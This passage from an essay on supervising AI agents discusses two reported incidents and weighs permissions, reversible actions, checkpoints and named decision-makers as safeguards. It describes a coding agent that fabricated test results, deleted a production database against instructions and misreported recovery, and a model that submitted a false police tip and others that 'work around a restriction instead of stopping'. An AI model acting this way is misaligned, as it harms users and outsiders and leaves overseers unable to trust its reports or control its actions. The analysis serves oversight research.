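These supervision results come entirely from a simulation. The researchers built in the assumption that checking weakens the knock-on effect. They applied the same penalty to a handover whether the person had been away for a minute or a day, which leaves out the problem of operators who have lost track of the work. They also assumed that the supervisor sees each error promptly.

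### A deleted database and a false tip

Yan and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database after the user had repeatedly told it to restrict its changes. The agent had earlier invented data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that nobody could recover the database.

The user had the authority to stop the agent at any time. By Yan and colleagues' reasoning, the invented results were a warning to take back control. But false test results are hard to notice because they look like success, and a person who relies on the agent's reports about its own work can't check them independently. The false report about recovery could have done further harm if the user had believed it and not tried to recover the data. The agent was able to ignore the user's instructions because it had access to the live database. Whoever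 granted that access could have prevented the deletion by withholding it, without knowing anything about the session.

The second case had no user. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

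The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

Nobody was watching when the model submitted the form, so only the people who had written the instructions and connected the test to the live internet could have stopped it. They knew that the model would visit random pages, but not which ones. The police who received the tip did not know that a machine had written it, and Anthropic apparently had not looked at its records of the test. The control gap lasted for weeks, and the ability to pause an agent did not help because no one knew there was a reason to pause it.

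Anthropic disclosed the case with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged their real-world impact minimal. Most were examples of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as Fortune quotes the report. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

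### Four remedies

Both incidents suggest ways to keep an agent's mistakes small, but the remedies work at different moments and fail for different reasons.

| Remedy | The deleted database | The false tip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | An agent without write access could not have deleted it | A block on submitting forms would have stopped it | Somebody has to foresee what is dangerous |
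| Reversible actions | A backup that the agent could not touch would have limited the loss | The model could have saved a draft, but nobody can unsend a tip | Useless once other people have acted on the result |
| Checkpoints | The agent would have had to ask before deleting | The test had no one to ask | People approve by habit |
| One named decision-maker | The user was already in charge | Someone with the duty to read the records might have found it sooner | The person may lack the time or information to decide |

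Limited permissions are the strongest of the four because they do not depend on anyone's attention at the time. Yan and colleagues call permissions and the separation of test systems from live ones the first line of defence. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. These limits make agents less useful, since an agent that can't reach the live system can't repair it. Permissions also depend on foresight, and the list of forbidden actions in the police test was sensible but left out forms. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed, but it expects vague tasks to remain common in ordinary use.

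An agent can do more without constant approval when its actions are reversible. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A caseworker can easily edit a pending note, whereas undoing a submitted filing may require a formal appeal, even if an official approved both. Their tactic of write staging builds on this difference. Agents have an advantage over vehicles here, because a software user can often make an irreversible action reversible by working on a copy, which is impossible for a car at a bend.

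Checkpoints are for the irreversible actions that remain. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask about four of them instead of all 500. This should reduce fatigue, but it won't be enough alone, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people judge better when they see a whole proposal in plain language than when they see a line of code. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which doesn't mean they would notice a dangerous step in it.

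An agent can also decide for itself when to stop and ask, which Safin and Balta call escalation. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But escalation fails when an agent meets a restriction and looks for a way around it, a behavior Anthropic calls persistence. A fixed checkpoint is safer for any action that designers know in advance is dangerous.

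Naming one decision-maker settles who should answer the agent's question, which matters when several people share an agent or it runs overnight. The rule about ability, authority and responsibility applies here too. Someone who has to approve hundreds of commands a day has the authority but can't realistically judge each one, and could easily become another moral crumple zone. Naming someone helps only if that person also gets few enough decisions, a readable account of each one, and records that the agent did not write.

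### Testing the comparison

An independent team could repeat the planted-command experiment on developers' own projects, where a mistake could damage their work. The team could randomly assign developers to approve every command, only the irreversible ones, or a plan at the start. About 200 developers in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14 per cent from one of 25 per cent. The team should also count how often developers refuse harmless actions.

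A small addition would test whether being able to pause makes supervising agents different from supervising cars. Some participants would see a plain description of what each command would do and have to wait thirty seconds before answering the prompt. If they caught most of the dangerous commands, that would mean people can supervise agents well when the software makes them use time that drivers don't have. If they still missed most of them, the problem would be attention, and the research on control rooms and cars would apply almost directly.

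Testing whether people lose track of an agent's work would take a longer experiment. An agent could work on a project for an hour and make one serious error. Half of the participants would follow it step by step, while the rest would do something else and then take over. Researchers would measure who finds the error, how long it takes, and whether they manage to restore what the agent damaged. Anthropic's figures on interruptions can't be used to answer this, because they count only the times when a user stepped in.

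Companies could supply the remaining evidence from their own records. For each harmful action they discover, they could publish how long a person took to notice it and whether anyone managed to undo it. If people reversed nearly all of these actions before anyone else was affected, slow and inattentive supervision would matter much less for agents than for drivers. If many cases were like the police tip, being able to undo an action in principle would give little protection, because nobody would check in time to do it.
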